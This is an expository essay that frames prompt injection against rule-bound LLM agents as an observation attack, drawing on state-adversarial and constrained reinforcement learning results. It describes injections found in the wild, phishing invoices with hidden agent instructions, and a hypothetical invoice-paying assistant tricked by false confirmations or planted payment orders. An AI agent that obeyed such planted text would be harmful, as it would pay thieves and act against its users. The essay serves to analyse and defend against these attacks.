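# Prompt injection as an observation attack on rule-bound language model agents

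## What happens when an agent with rules reads text it cannot trust?

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text in a language model's input to make the model act against the intentions of its user or developer. When language models only answered questions, the usual damage was a bad answer. Many now work as agents that read email, browse the web, run other programs and sometimes spend money, usually under rules set by a developer or user. An agent has to read text from strangers to do its job, and any of that text may contain an attack.

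Reinforcement learning concerns agents that choose actions to collect rewards over time. Researchers in robust reinforcement learning study a problem that looks similar to prompt injection: how well these agents do when an adversary interferes, for instance by tampering with their sensors. The field has precise definitions and proofs, including some for agents that must stay within a safety limit. Whether any of this applies to an agent whose "sensor" is an inbox depends a good deal on how that agent works.

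### One stream of text

A language model agent is a language model that acts in a loop, calling tools and reading what they return. A tool is an ordinary program, such as one that fetches an email or sends a bank payment. The loop runs like this:

1. The developer's instructions and the user's request go into the model's context, the text on which it bases its output.
2. The model writes a tool call.
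3. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the returned text to the context.
4. The model processes the whole context again, now longer, and writes either another tool call or a final answer.

*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models the loop with τ as the user's instruction, aᵢ as the i-th tool call and oᵢ as the text that comes back. The action at step t is a function of everything before it: aₜ = A(τ, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁).

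The formula keeps the instruction τ apart from the returned texts, but the separation is much weaker inside the model. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports remarks made at a June 2026 conference by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). Fogel said that language models process their input as a single sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), and that no mechanism reliably enforces a privilege boundary between the developer's instructions, the user's request and the content an agent retrieves. Developers can mark where an email begins and ends and train a model to respect the marks, but this only makes some outputs more likely than others. By contrast, a conventional invoicing program copies an amount out of a form field, and unless the program has a bug, nothing a stranger types into that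 field becomes an instruction.

Injection comes in two forms. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) defines a direct injection as one in which the attacker enters malicious commands straight into the prompt. In an indirect injection, the commands sit in outside data such as an email, a document or a calendar invitation. Indirect injections arrive in untrusted content, meaning text the agent reads that neither its user nor its developer wrote or vouched for. The attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only needs to be able to put content somewhere the agent will look. Gavish (2026) points out in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the user may not have to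 type anything. This matters for an assistant that works through an inbox unprompted.

Chen and colleagues assume that the user is honest and that the attacker cannot see the developer's instructions, the user's request or the model's parameters. The attacker controls one source that the agent will read and replaces its content with a text p, so that oₜ = p at some step. The attacker chooses p to maximise the probability that the agent takes a particular target action at any point in the run. Chen and colleagues call the planted text a "corrupted observation".

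### Does anyone do this outside a laboratory?

Prompt injection does occur on the public web, though much of it is cruder and less criminal than the research literature might suggest. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then reviewed the matches, partly by hand, because tutorials and news stories about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Fewer than half of the matches were actual injections, leaving 12,075 on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages per million. The true figure is probably higher, because a phrase search misses disguised or non-English wording and a general crawl misses sites that show the planted text only to AI agents.

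Site operators placed about 81% of these injections themselves. Many were defensive, telling scrapers not to collect personal data or copyrighted text, or asking any AI that filled in a form to identify itself. The team then added results from two more search services, and of the 15,387 injections in total, only 13 tried to extract secrets or hidden instructions. Large companies have also used the technique on visiting agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cloud provider, in an effort to prevent abuse, had used injected prompts to ask agents for their operating instructions and for local data, and that it will stop doing so.

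Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the planted text works by asking 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of the injections, with each page presented in four formats. When the page was plain text, the models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs, and the small models did so in 8%. In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction and complied anyway. These models had no tools, so the figures measure how easily a page can disrupt a summary, not how often an agent would take a harmful action.

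The malicious share seems to be growing. Google ran a similar search on successive versions of the same web archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but did not give absolute counts. It judged the injections to be unsophisticated.

Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing messages designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. Later that month Sublime Security, another email security company, observed an invoice fraud built the same way. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes the messages as invoices for about $88,000, mostly addressed to financial controllers, with a made-up reply chain and a discount about to expire. They looked like an ordinary scam to a human reader, but they also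 contained an instruction, invisible on screen, for any agent that summarised or acted on the recipient's mail.

### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose an assistant has access to a small company's inbox and bank account. It reads incoming invoices and pays them, under one rule that it must not make any payment above £500 without the user's confirmation. The user may confirm in a chat window or by email, so the assistant learns of a confirmation by reading, as it learns of everything else.

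The assistant can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". According to Poireault's report of Fogel's talk, attacks have also worked against agents with only two of these three features.

Two attacks on this assistant will be useful throughout.

- **The false confirmation.** A genuine supplier's invoice for £2,000 is waiting, and the user has not yet approved it. The attacker sends an email falsely reporting that the user has confirmed. The email contains no order. If the report were true, paying would be the right thing to do.
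- **The different payment.** The attacker sends an email telling the assistant to pay some other sum to some other account. This email need not contain a single false statement about the invoices or about the user.

The second attack can succeed without breaking the rule, since a payment of £400 to a thief needs no confirmation. Scammers may already be using this approach. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a live website, disguised as documentation for a programming library, with hidden text directing agents to buy a $3 licence. Zscaler built an agent with payment tools and no spending limit, and tested it in a sandbox with 26 different models. Four of them paid. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for, so the wallet is not evidence that a real agent paid. Zscaler's director of security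 research told SC Media that the scammer may have chosen the low price to stay well within agents' typical spending limits.

### States, rewards and costs

To ask how safe the assistant is, one needs a way of writing down what it is doing. Reinforcement learning's usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Time runs in steps. At each step the world is in some state, the agent acts, a reward follows, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. For the invoice assistant the pieces are these:

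- The *state*, s, is how things actually stand: which invoices are due and to whom, how much money is in the account, whether the user has confirmed the £2,000 payment.
- The *observation* is what the agent sees, here the text of an email. In the basic MDP the agent sees the state itself, as a chess program sees the board. The invoice assistant only ever sees text about it.
- An *action*, a, is a tool call, such as paying an invoice, asking the user or opening the next email.
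- The *policy*, π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. For the assistant this is the language model together with its instructions. (Strictly, the model responds to its whole context, so earlier emails still count as part of what it observes now.)
- The *reward*, r, is a number that scores each step. Let it be 1 when the assistant pays a genuine invoice and 0 otherwise.

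Rewards that come sooner usually count for more. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much more: a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, an invoice paid three steps from now is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. Since both the model's output and the world's response can vary, the same policy earns different totals on different runs. Its *expected value* is the average of those totals, with each possible run weighted by its probability:

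V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

None of this expresses the £500 rule yet. A designer could subtract a penalty for each forbidden payment, but enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. If a breach costs 5 points and lets the assistant pay six more invoices, then, ignoring the discount, breaking the rule leaves it a point ahead. A *constrained* Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two accounts separate. The agent receives a *cost*, c, alongside the reward, and must maximise expected reward while keeping expected total cost at or below a threshold κ:

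maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ κ

For the assistant, c is 1 whenever it pays more than £500 without the user's confirmation, and 0 otherwise. Setting κ = 0 rules out every policy with any chance of breaking the rule. This is hard for a language model to meet, because it samples its words and usually leaves some small probability on the wrong action. A designer might choose κ = 0.01, which for a single decision means at most a 1% chance of a forbidden payment. The constraint limits an average, so an individual run may still break the rule.

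Suppose the user has not confirmed the £2,000 invoice and the assistant has one decision to make. To use invented numbers, it pays with probability 0.002 if it has read only the invoice, and with probability 0.3 if it has also read the attacker's email containing a false confirmation. The email therefore raises the expected cost from 0.002, which is well below the threshold, to 0.3, which is thirty times the threshold. The policy π is the same function in both cases, and only the observation differs. The cost depends on the true state, but the policy can respond only to what the assistant has read, some of which the attacker can write.

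Expected reward also rises, from 0.002 to 0.3, because the invoice is genuine and paying it earns a point. A developer who monitored only the reward would think the assistant had improved.

If the thief asks for £400 and the assistant pays, the cost is zero, so the assistant has fully complied with the CMDP's constraint even though it has paid a thief. We could add a second cost for paying money that the company doesn't owe, but the assistant would still have to find out what the company owes by reading its mail.

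The standard model of a corrupted sensor in robust reinforcement learning is the state-adversarial MDP, in which an adversary replaces the true reading with a false one from a limited set. The false confirmation fits this model fairly well, since "confirmed" replaces "not confirmed". The different payment fits less well, because an order is not obviously a reading of anything. If we treat both emails as corrupted readings anyway, can we use the theory to determine how safe the assistant is, by finding an upper bound on its expected cost across every email an attacker might send and checking whether that bound is below κ?

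## What does robust reinforcement learning prove about corrupted observations?

Robust reinforcement learning has an upper bound of roughly this kind. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a model of agents with unreliable or hacked sensors. In that model, the bound limits how much reward an agent can lose to false observations. Applying it to the £500 rule requires extending it from reward to costs.

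### The state-adversarial MDP

A state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) is an ordinary MDP plus an adversary, ν. Each state s also has a perturbation set B(s), which contains the observations the adversary may show when s is the true state. One step runs like this:

1. The world is in the true state s, which the adversary knows.
2. The adversary picks an observation ν(s) from B(s).
3. The agent sees only ν(s) and draws its action a with probability π(a|ν(s)).
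4. The reward and the next state follow from a and the true state s.

The false confirmation, for example, causes the assistant to send the payment from the user's account, but the user still has not approved it. The adversary knows the policy π and tries to minimize the agent's expected total reward.

The partially observable MDP (POMDP), an earlier model of agents that see the world imperfectly, assumes that each state produces each observation with a fixed probability. A thermometer might read two degrees high one time in ten, and an agent that knows this can allow for it. An adversary, however, can change the error rate. If an assistant trusted confirmation emails because only one in a thousand is false, an attacker who knew this could send more false ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that fixed observation probabilities cannot describe the worst case. *Robust Reinforcement Learning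 on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by much the same team, shows that once the adversary's strategy is fixed, the agent's problem is a POMDP. The goal in an SA-MDP is a policy that performs well across a family of POMDPs, one for each strategy the adversary might choose.

B(s) must be limited, because an adversary who can show anything in any state makes the observations worthless. Usually B(s) contains near neighbours of s, such as all readings within a sensor's margin of error. In the 2020 experiments, the state is a list of numbers, and the adversary may shift each number by at most ε. For Atari games, ε is 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is one level of brightness per pixel. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) uses the same kind of set and lists six earlier papers that do so. It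 is much less clear what B(s) should be for an inbox, where a false email need not be close to a true one.

### How bad can the worst adversary be?

If the agent's policy is fixed, working out the worst that can happen to it is fairly easy. Let V(s) be the expected total reward from state s under the worst adversary. Zhang and colleagues prove that

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

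Here p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′, and R(s,a,s′) is the reward for that step. The bracketed term is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The two sums average this term over the actions the agent might take after seeing ŝ and over the possible next states. The minimum is the value of this average under the false observation that makes it lowest.

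V appears on both sides of the equation, so we solve it by repetition. We start with any guess, such as zero for every state, put it into the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. This makes the operation a contraction, so the guesses always converge on a single answer. When γ is 0.9, the error falls below 1% of its initial value after 44 passes.

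This works because the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, in which its actions are the false observations and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. A worst adversary therefore always exists, and it does not need to randomise.

Corrupted observations can do a lot of damage even when the agent's policy is optimal without an attack. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues calculated the exact optimal policy for an agent crossing a small grid to a target while avoiding traps. The adversary could report the agent's position as one of the four neighbouring cells, and the optimal adversary repeatedly sent the agent into a trap. The experiment used no neural network, so the failure could not have come from a network misreading its input.

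### Why no policy is best everywhere

Finding a good policy is harder than evaluating one. Zhang and colleagues show this with an example of three states in a circle, S1, S2 and S3. At each step, the agent can stay or move to the next state. It earns a reward of 1 for moving from S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

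| Policy | Start in S1 | Start in S2 | Start in S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in S1, stay in S2 and S3 (no adversary) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy against the worst adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, against the worst adversary | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move, against the worst adversary | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin, against the worst adversary | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the first row is optimal without an adversary. An adversary can reduce its reward to zero by showing S2 when the agent is in S1, so that it stays, and S1 when the agent is anywhere else, so that it moves. The same kind of attack works on six of the eight deterministic policies, those whose actions depend on the observation. The other two, always staying and always moving, ignore their observations. The coin toss also ignores them, and it picks the rewarded action half the time whatever the adversary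 does.

In an ordinary MDP, for any random policy, some deterministic policy does at least as well from every state. Here, no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin flip from all three states. Always moving does worse from every state, while always staying earns twice as much as the coin flip from S2 and S3 but nothing from S1.

No policy, including the coin, is best from every starting state. Always staying earns 100 from S2 and S3, so a best policy would have to earn 100 there too. To do that, it would have to stay whenever it saw S2 or S3, and also whenever it saw S1, since the adversary can show S1 in those states. But then, starting from S1, it would stay there forever and earn 0, while the coin earns 50.

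All of these policies react only to the current observation. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a policy with memory could be best from every start. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three states to prove that such a policy does not always exist. An agent with memory can count its steps, so it could move once and then stay forever, which earns the full 100 from S1 whatever the adversary shows. But if the agent starts in S3, the same plan takes it to S1, where it stays and earns nothing. The adversary can prevent the agent from learning where it began by showing it the same state at every step.

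The problem goes away if one specifies how likely each starting state is. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that an optimal policy with memory then exists, at least when the numbers of states, actions and observations are finite. This policy is one half of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. For example, if the three starting states are equally likely, always staying earns about 66.7 on average and the coin earns 50, so always staying is better.

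Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion about the original problem in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*. They assume that a false observation never changes which action is best. For instance, faint noise on the screen in Pong does not change where the paddle should go. They prove that, under this assumption, the ordinary optimal policy is also optimal against every adversary, from every state. They also argue that states which break the assumption are very rare in complex tasks. On their account, trained agents fail because ordinary training keeps the average error small, while an adversary searches for where it is largest.

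This assumption seems plausible for sensor noise, but it fails in the three-state example. It also fails for the false confirmation, because the agent should pay a confirmed invoice but ask about an unconfirmed one.

### A limit on the loss

Even where no best policy exists, one can limit how much a given policy loses. Write V(s) for the policy's value without an adversary and Ṽ(s) for its value under the worst one. Zhang and colleagues state the following bound:

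max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|

D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1. The false confirmation raised the invoice assistant's chance of paying from 0.002 to 0.3, so the distance is at least 0.298. The bound uses the largest such distance between the agent's response to a true state and its response to any false observation allowed in that state.

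The proof uses the fact that an agent under attack behaves exactly like an unattacked agent with a different policy, one that does in state s what the original would do on seeing ν(s). It then needs to bound the difference in value between two policies whose action probabilities are close in every state. Achiam and colleagues had already derived such a bound in work on constrained policy optimisation, a method for training agents under constraints. The 1 inside the bracket accounts for the immediate difference in reward between different actions. The γ/(1 − γ)² term accounts for the further losses that build up because those actions also lead to different states.

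In the three-state example, the bound is exact for the coin toss. Its action probabilities don't depend on the observation, so the distance and the loss are both 0. For the policy that depends on the observation, the distance is 1 and the bound is 19,802, although the true loss is 100, the largest possible. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound falls below that maximum only if no false observation can shift the probability of any action by more than about half a percentage point.

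The published α is also slightly too small, because the 2020 proof omits a division by 1 − γ in the first term of the inequality of Achiam and colleagues. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) includes that division. Restoring it gives α = 2 · max|R|/(1 − γ)².

A small example shows that the omission matters. Suppose γ = 0.5 and an agent earns 1 at every step until it makes a wrong move, then earns −1 at that step and every later one. If false observations raise the chance of a wrong move at each step from 0 to 1%, the agent loses about 0.079, which is more than the published bound of 0.06 but within the corrected bound of 0.08. At γ = 0.99 the correction is only 1%, and the main use of the theorem does not depend on the exact constant.

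### Training agents to be smooth

The bound is mainly used in training. Since α is the same for every policy, a designer who wants a smaller bound has to reduce the total variation distance. Zhang and colleagues do this with a smoothness regulariser, an extra penalty in the training objective. For each state the agent visits, the training program searches B(s) for the false observation that would change the agent's action probabilities the most, and penalises the agent by the size of that change. The agent learns to respond to similar observations with similar actions.

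In practice, the training penalty does not match the theorem exactly. Total variation is awkward to compute for continuous actions, so the penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives an upper bound on total variation. The theorem also takes the worst case over all states, but training can only sum the penalty over states the agent has visited.

The regulariser still works well. In Pong, an ordinary agent scored a perfect 21, but changing each pixel by at most one brightness level reduced its score to −21, the worst possible. An agent trained with the regulariser scored 21 with or without the attack. In a task where a simulated humanoid learns to walk, the strongest of five attacks cut an ordinary agent's reward from 5,271 to 884. The reward for the better of two regularised agents fell from 6,624 to 6,074. Agents that were simply trained on attacked observations did badly here,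 earning no more than 234 even without an attack.

Results like these depend on which attacks the researchers try. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the adversary, since it faces an MDP. On a simulated four-legged robot, the strongest attack from the earlier paper had cut a regularised agent's reward from 4,292 to 3,412, and the learned adversary cut it to 2,511.

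Smoothness can also reduce performance. On a hopping robot, a regularised agent earned a reward of 3,705 without attack, but only 1,436 when the penalty was very heavy. The coin toss is the extreme case. It is perfectly smooth, so false observations can't reduce its reward, but it earns only half of what an agent could earn by observing where it is. The bound limits only how much reward an attack can remove, so an agent can satisfy it and still earn little.

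### Attack is easier than defence

Observations are only one of the things an attacker can tamper with. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four attack surfaces, which come up in this order within a single step:

- **State.** The attacker changes the world itself. Someone alters a supplier's bank details in the company's records, and the assistant reads the altered record correctly.
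- **Observation.** The attacker changes what the agent sees, as in the false confirmation.
- **Action.** The attacker changes the agent's action before it takes effect. The assistant orders a payment to the supplier, and a different order reaches the bank.
- **Reward.** The attacker changes the feedback the agent gets, for instance by crediting it with an invoice it never paid.

Each surface has its own set of feasible changes, just as B(s) limits false observations. The attacker also has its own reward, which might be the agent's reward with the sign reversed, or 1 whenever the agent takes an action the attacker has chosen. The second reward is close to the aim of the injection attacker described by Chen and colleagues, which is to get one particular tool call.

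Against a fixed policy, the attacker's problem is again an MDP, which McMahan and colleagues call the meta-MDP. Each of its states records what has happened so far in the current step, starting with the state of the world and adding the observation, the action and the reward in turn. At each of these points the attacker chooses among the feasible changes, and the agent's policy is part of the environment. Since each original step now takes four moves, the discount factor becomes γ^(1/4).

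An optimal policy for the meta-MDP is an optimal attack. Standard methods find it in polynomial time, so the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If the attacker changes the rewards, they must take finitely many values. An attacker who doesn't know the agent's policy can learn the attack by trial and error in a polynomial number of attempts. The result extends to agents with a limited memory, but the problem then includes a table of the agent's response to every possible history, and that table grows exponentially with the length of the memory.

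The defender has a harder problem because it must commit to a policy before the attacker picks the best response. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard when observation attacks are possible. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

The proof starts with any POMDP in which each state s always produces the same observation o(s), and lets B(s) contain only o(s). The attacker then has only one option, so finding the best defence is the same as solving the POMDP, which earlier work had shown to be NP-hard. The problem is therefore hard even without a clever attacker, because the agent has to act without seeing the true state.

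If the agent sees the true state and the attacker can use only the other three surfaces, the defence problem becomes much easier. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the defender can solve the problem in polynomial time by working backwards from the last step, since at each point it knows what the attacker would do next.

An agent can sometimes avoid an attack without losing reward, as a small experiment by McMahan and colleagues shows. The agent had 20 steps to cross a 10-by-10 grid containing lava, and the attacker could interfere only in two corners. The agent's usual route earned a reward of 3. Optimal attacks reduced this to 0 when they changed the agent's true position, to −100 when they changed its observed position, and to −160 when they changed its actions. The optimal defence was to take a route between the two corners, where the attacker could not interfere, and it still earned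 3.

### Using what came before

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as problems grow, so an algorithm can still work on some problems. Kaplowitz and colleagues give the first algorithm that computes near-optimal policies with memory for an SA-MDP, provided the starting-state probabilities are known. They split each step into two turns, in which the adversary chooses an observation and then the agent acts. This turns the SA-MDP into a type of game for which a solver already existed. They tested the method on small games whose solutions they could check analytically, and then on the Atari game Freeway, looking 12 steps ahead.

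Memory helps the defender because the past rules out some false observations. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Sun and Zheng (2024) have the agent keep a list of the states it might be in. Suppose a robot's position reading can be wrong by up to one metre, and the robot knows that it is between 3 and 5 metres along a corridor. It moves forward one metre, so it must now be between 4 and 6. If the next reading is 7 metres, the true position is between 6 and 8, so the robot can work out that it is at exactly 6 metres even though the reading is false. When several candidates remain, the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case value among them.

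Some experiments support giving agents a memory. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues found that a policy with eight memory states could almost cancel the adversary's effect in the grid with traps, although that adversary's strategy was fixed and known. They also trained agents with both memory and the smoothness penalty against an adversary that kept learning. On the four-legged robot, an agent trained this way earned a reward of 5,359 without attack and 3,765 under the strongest attack, compared with 4,292 and 2,511 for the agent that had only the penalty.

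Sun and Zheng's agent needs to know how the world can change from one step to the next and how far an observation can be from the truth to narrow down its list of possible true states. Sun and Zheng leave open whether a stronger attacker could exploit or manipulate the agent's beliefs.

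## What changes when the agent must also obey a constraint?

An attacker who wants an agent to break a rule has no particular reason to lower the agent's reward. The bound from Zhang and colleagues limits how much reward false observations can take away, so it does not cover an attack that makes the agent break the rule while its reward stays the same or even increases.

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) puts the same kind of adversary into a constrained MDP and shows, counterintuitively, that an attacker can make an agent break its rules by helping it earn more reward. The paper studies robots, but constrained MDPs can also describe language models. For instance, *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) treats each next token as an action and sets a cost budget for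 harmful output.

### Policies that earn too much

Write V_r(π) for a policy's expected total reward and V_c(π) for its expected total cost. Liu and colleagues use these two numbers to define three terms:

- A *feasible* policy keeps the constraint, so V_c(π) ≤ κ.
- An *optimal* policy, π\*, is feasible, and no other feasible policy earns more.
- A *tempting* policy earns more than the optimal one, so V_r(π) > V_r(π\*).

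Every tempting policy breaks the constraint, because by definition it earns more reward than any feasible policy. Some problems have no tempting policies, so the constraint does not lower the highest reward an agent can earn in them.

The invoice assistant does have tempting policies. Suppose the £2,000 invoice is due and the user has not confirmed it. The assistant can pay at once or ask the user first. Any payment today earns a reward of 1, but paying without confirmation also incurs a cost of 1. If the assistant asks, the user confirms the same day with probability 0.6 and the assistant then pays. If the user does not confirm that day, the assistant earns nothing.

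If the assistant pays at once with probability q, its expected reward is q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 + 0.4q, and its expected cost is q. This example uses a looser threshold, κ = 0.1 instead of the earlier 0.01, to make the numbers easier to follow.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask first | 0.60 | 0 | Feasible |
| Pay at once 10% of the time | 0.64 | 0.1 | Optimal |
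| Pay at once half the time | 0.80 | 0.5 | Tempting |
| Always pay at once | 1.00 | 1 | Tempting |

### Why the best policy has no margin

The optimal policy in the table uses its whole cost budget. Liu and colleagues prove that this always happens, meaning V_c(π\*) = κ, when tempting policies exist.

Suppose the optimal policy cost less than κ. Take any tempting policy π′, which must cost more than κ. At the start of each run, toss a biased coin, and follow π′ for the whole run with probability

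α = (κ − V_c(π\*)) / (V_c(π′) − V_c(π\*))

and π\* otherwise. The expected cost of this mixture is exactly κ, so it is feasible. It also earns more than π\*, because part of the time it follows a policy that earns more. So π\* was not optimal after all. For the assistant, mixing "always ask first" with "always pay at once" gives α = 0.1, which is the policy in the second row.

The agent has to remember the result of the coin toss for the whole run, so the proof covers policies with enough memory to do so. Liu and colleagues note that in most environments the optimal policy reaches the boundary without this memory.

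The result concerns expected cost. The best solution to a CMDP with κ = 0.1 has the assistant ask first in nine runs out of ten and break the rule in the tenth. A developer who wrote "no payment above £500 without confirmation" probably didn't want that. The expected cost of this policy is already at the threshold, so any false observation that raises it takes the agent over.

### Two attackers

Write π∘ν for the policy that π becomes under attack by the adversary ν. Liu and colleagues measure an attack in two ways:

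effectiveness = V_c(π∘ν) − V_c(π)

stealthiness = V_r(π∘ν) − V_r(π)

An attack is effective if it raises the expected cost and stealthy if it does not lower the expected reward. An effective attack does not necessarily make the agent violate the constraint, because a cost well below κ can rise somewhat without exceeding it.

Stealthiness matters because operators can often track performance more easily than safety. A robot's speed is visible all the time, while a safety problem may not show until a collision. Liu and colleagues count only a fall in reward as suspicious. They argue that an operator will investigate a self-driving car that arrives late, but probably not one that arrives early. They acknowledge that a stricter definition would also count a rise in reward. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) instead loosen the definition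 by allowing the attack to reduce reward by up to a tolerated amount.

The *maximum-cost attacker* chooses the false observations that maximize V_c(π∘ν), and the *maximum-reward attacker* chooses those that maximize V_r(π∘ν). Raising the reward works as an attack because false observations that raise the reward of an optimal policy turn it into a tempting policy, and every tempting policy breaks the constraint. The maximum-reward attacker therefore doesn't need to know what the constraint is.

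In the invoice example, the false confirmation makes the assistant pay every time, so its expected reward and expected cost are both 1. The stealthiness is 1 − 0.64 = +0.36 and the effectiveness is 1 − 0.1 = +0.9. Both attackers would send this email because it raises both reward and cost. An operator would notice little from a single invoice, since the assistant pays on the same day 64% of the time even without the attack.

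The argument about reward applies only to optimal policies. If the assistant always asked first, an email that made it pay at once 5% of the time would raise its reward from 0.60 to 0.62. The assistant's cost would be 0.05, still within the threshold.

As with the reward-minimising adversary, a best attack always exists. Computing it exactly is impractical for a robot with a neural network policy, so Liu and colleagues use an approximation. Let Q_c(s,a) be the expected total cost if the agent takes action a in state s and then carries on without attack. At each step, the practical maximum-cost attacker searches B(s) for the false observation ŝ with the largest value of

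Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Q_c(s,a)

The practical maximum-reward attacker uses the same formula with reward in place of cost. Both attackers choose each false observation as if it were the last, so they can miss attacks that need several in a row.

### How far can the cost rise?

A smooth policy limits the damage to cost as well as to reward. Liu and colleagues assume that

D_TV(π(·|s′), π(·|s)) ≤ L · ‖s′ − s‖

Here ‖s′ − s‖ is the distance between two states, and L is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the action probabilities change as the observation changes. B(s) is the set of states within a distance ε of s, so a false observation from this set can shift the action probabilities by at most Lε in total variation.

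Suppose the adversary falsifies one observation, in state s, and then stops. The expected cost rises by at most

2Lε · (p_s C_m + γC_m/(1 − γ))

C_m is the highest possible cost of a single step. An unsafe state is one that carries a cost, and p_s is the probability of entering one on the next step if the agent takes the most dangerous action available. The bracket is therefore the highest total cost that a wrong action can lead to. Its first term covers the next step, and its second covers all later steps, each at the maximum cost.

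If the adversary can falsify every observation, and the policy is feasible without an attack, then

V_c(π∘ν) ≤ κ + 2LεC_m · (1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²) · (max over s of p_s + γ/(1 − γ))

The last bracket, multiplied by 2LεC_m, is the one-step bound for the worst state. The middle bracket adds up the damage over the whole run. Its first term is the discounted number of steps, and its second accounts for states the agent visits only because of the attack. The proof uses the same inequality from Achiam and colleagues as the proof of the reward bound.

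The right-hand side equals κ only when L or ε is zero, meaning that the policy ignores its observations or the adversary cannot change them. Otherwise it exceeds κ, so the bound as stated does not guarantee that an attacked agent satisfies its constraint. However, the proof limits how far an attack can raise the policy's cost above its unattacked level, and uses κ only as a ceiling on that unattacked level. A policy whose unattacked cost is well below κ could therefore provably stay below κ under attack if Lε is small enough, which means very small when the discount factor is close to 1.

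Liu and colleagues also conclude from p_s that agents should stay away from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but following it barely changes the bound. In their experiments, γ is 0.995, so γ/(1 − γ) is 199, while p_s is at most 1.

### Training under attack

Another defence is to train the agent on false observations. A common way to train a constrained agent is to maximise V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − κ), where λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, sets how heavily exceeding the limit κ is penalised. The training program raises λ while V_c(π) is above κ and lowers it when V_c(π) is below. Unlike a fixed penalty, λ can keep rising until breaking the rule no longer increases the objective.

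Liu and colleagues build the attacker into this process:

1. The agent acts on false observations chosen by one of the two practical attackers.
2. The training program updates the policy and λ, using the rewards and costs that the agent actually received.
3. It updates the attacker to match the new policy, and the cycle starts again.

The perturbation range ε starts small and grows during training, because a strong attacker at the beginning could stop the agent from exploring.

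The method guarantees that a policy whose expected cost stays within κ under the true maximum-cost attacker also stays within κ under every other attacker limited to the same sets B(s). By definition, none of those attackers can cause a higher expected cost.

Training against the maximum-reward attacker gives a weaker guarantee. If a policy satisfies the constraint under that attack, no attacker can turn it into a tempting policy. But an attack can still break the constraint by raising the cost while lowering the reward, which does not produce a tempting policy.

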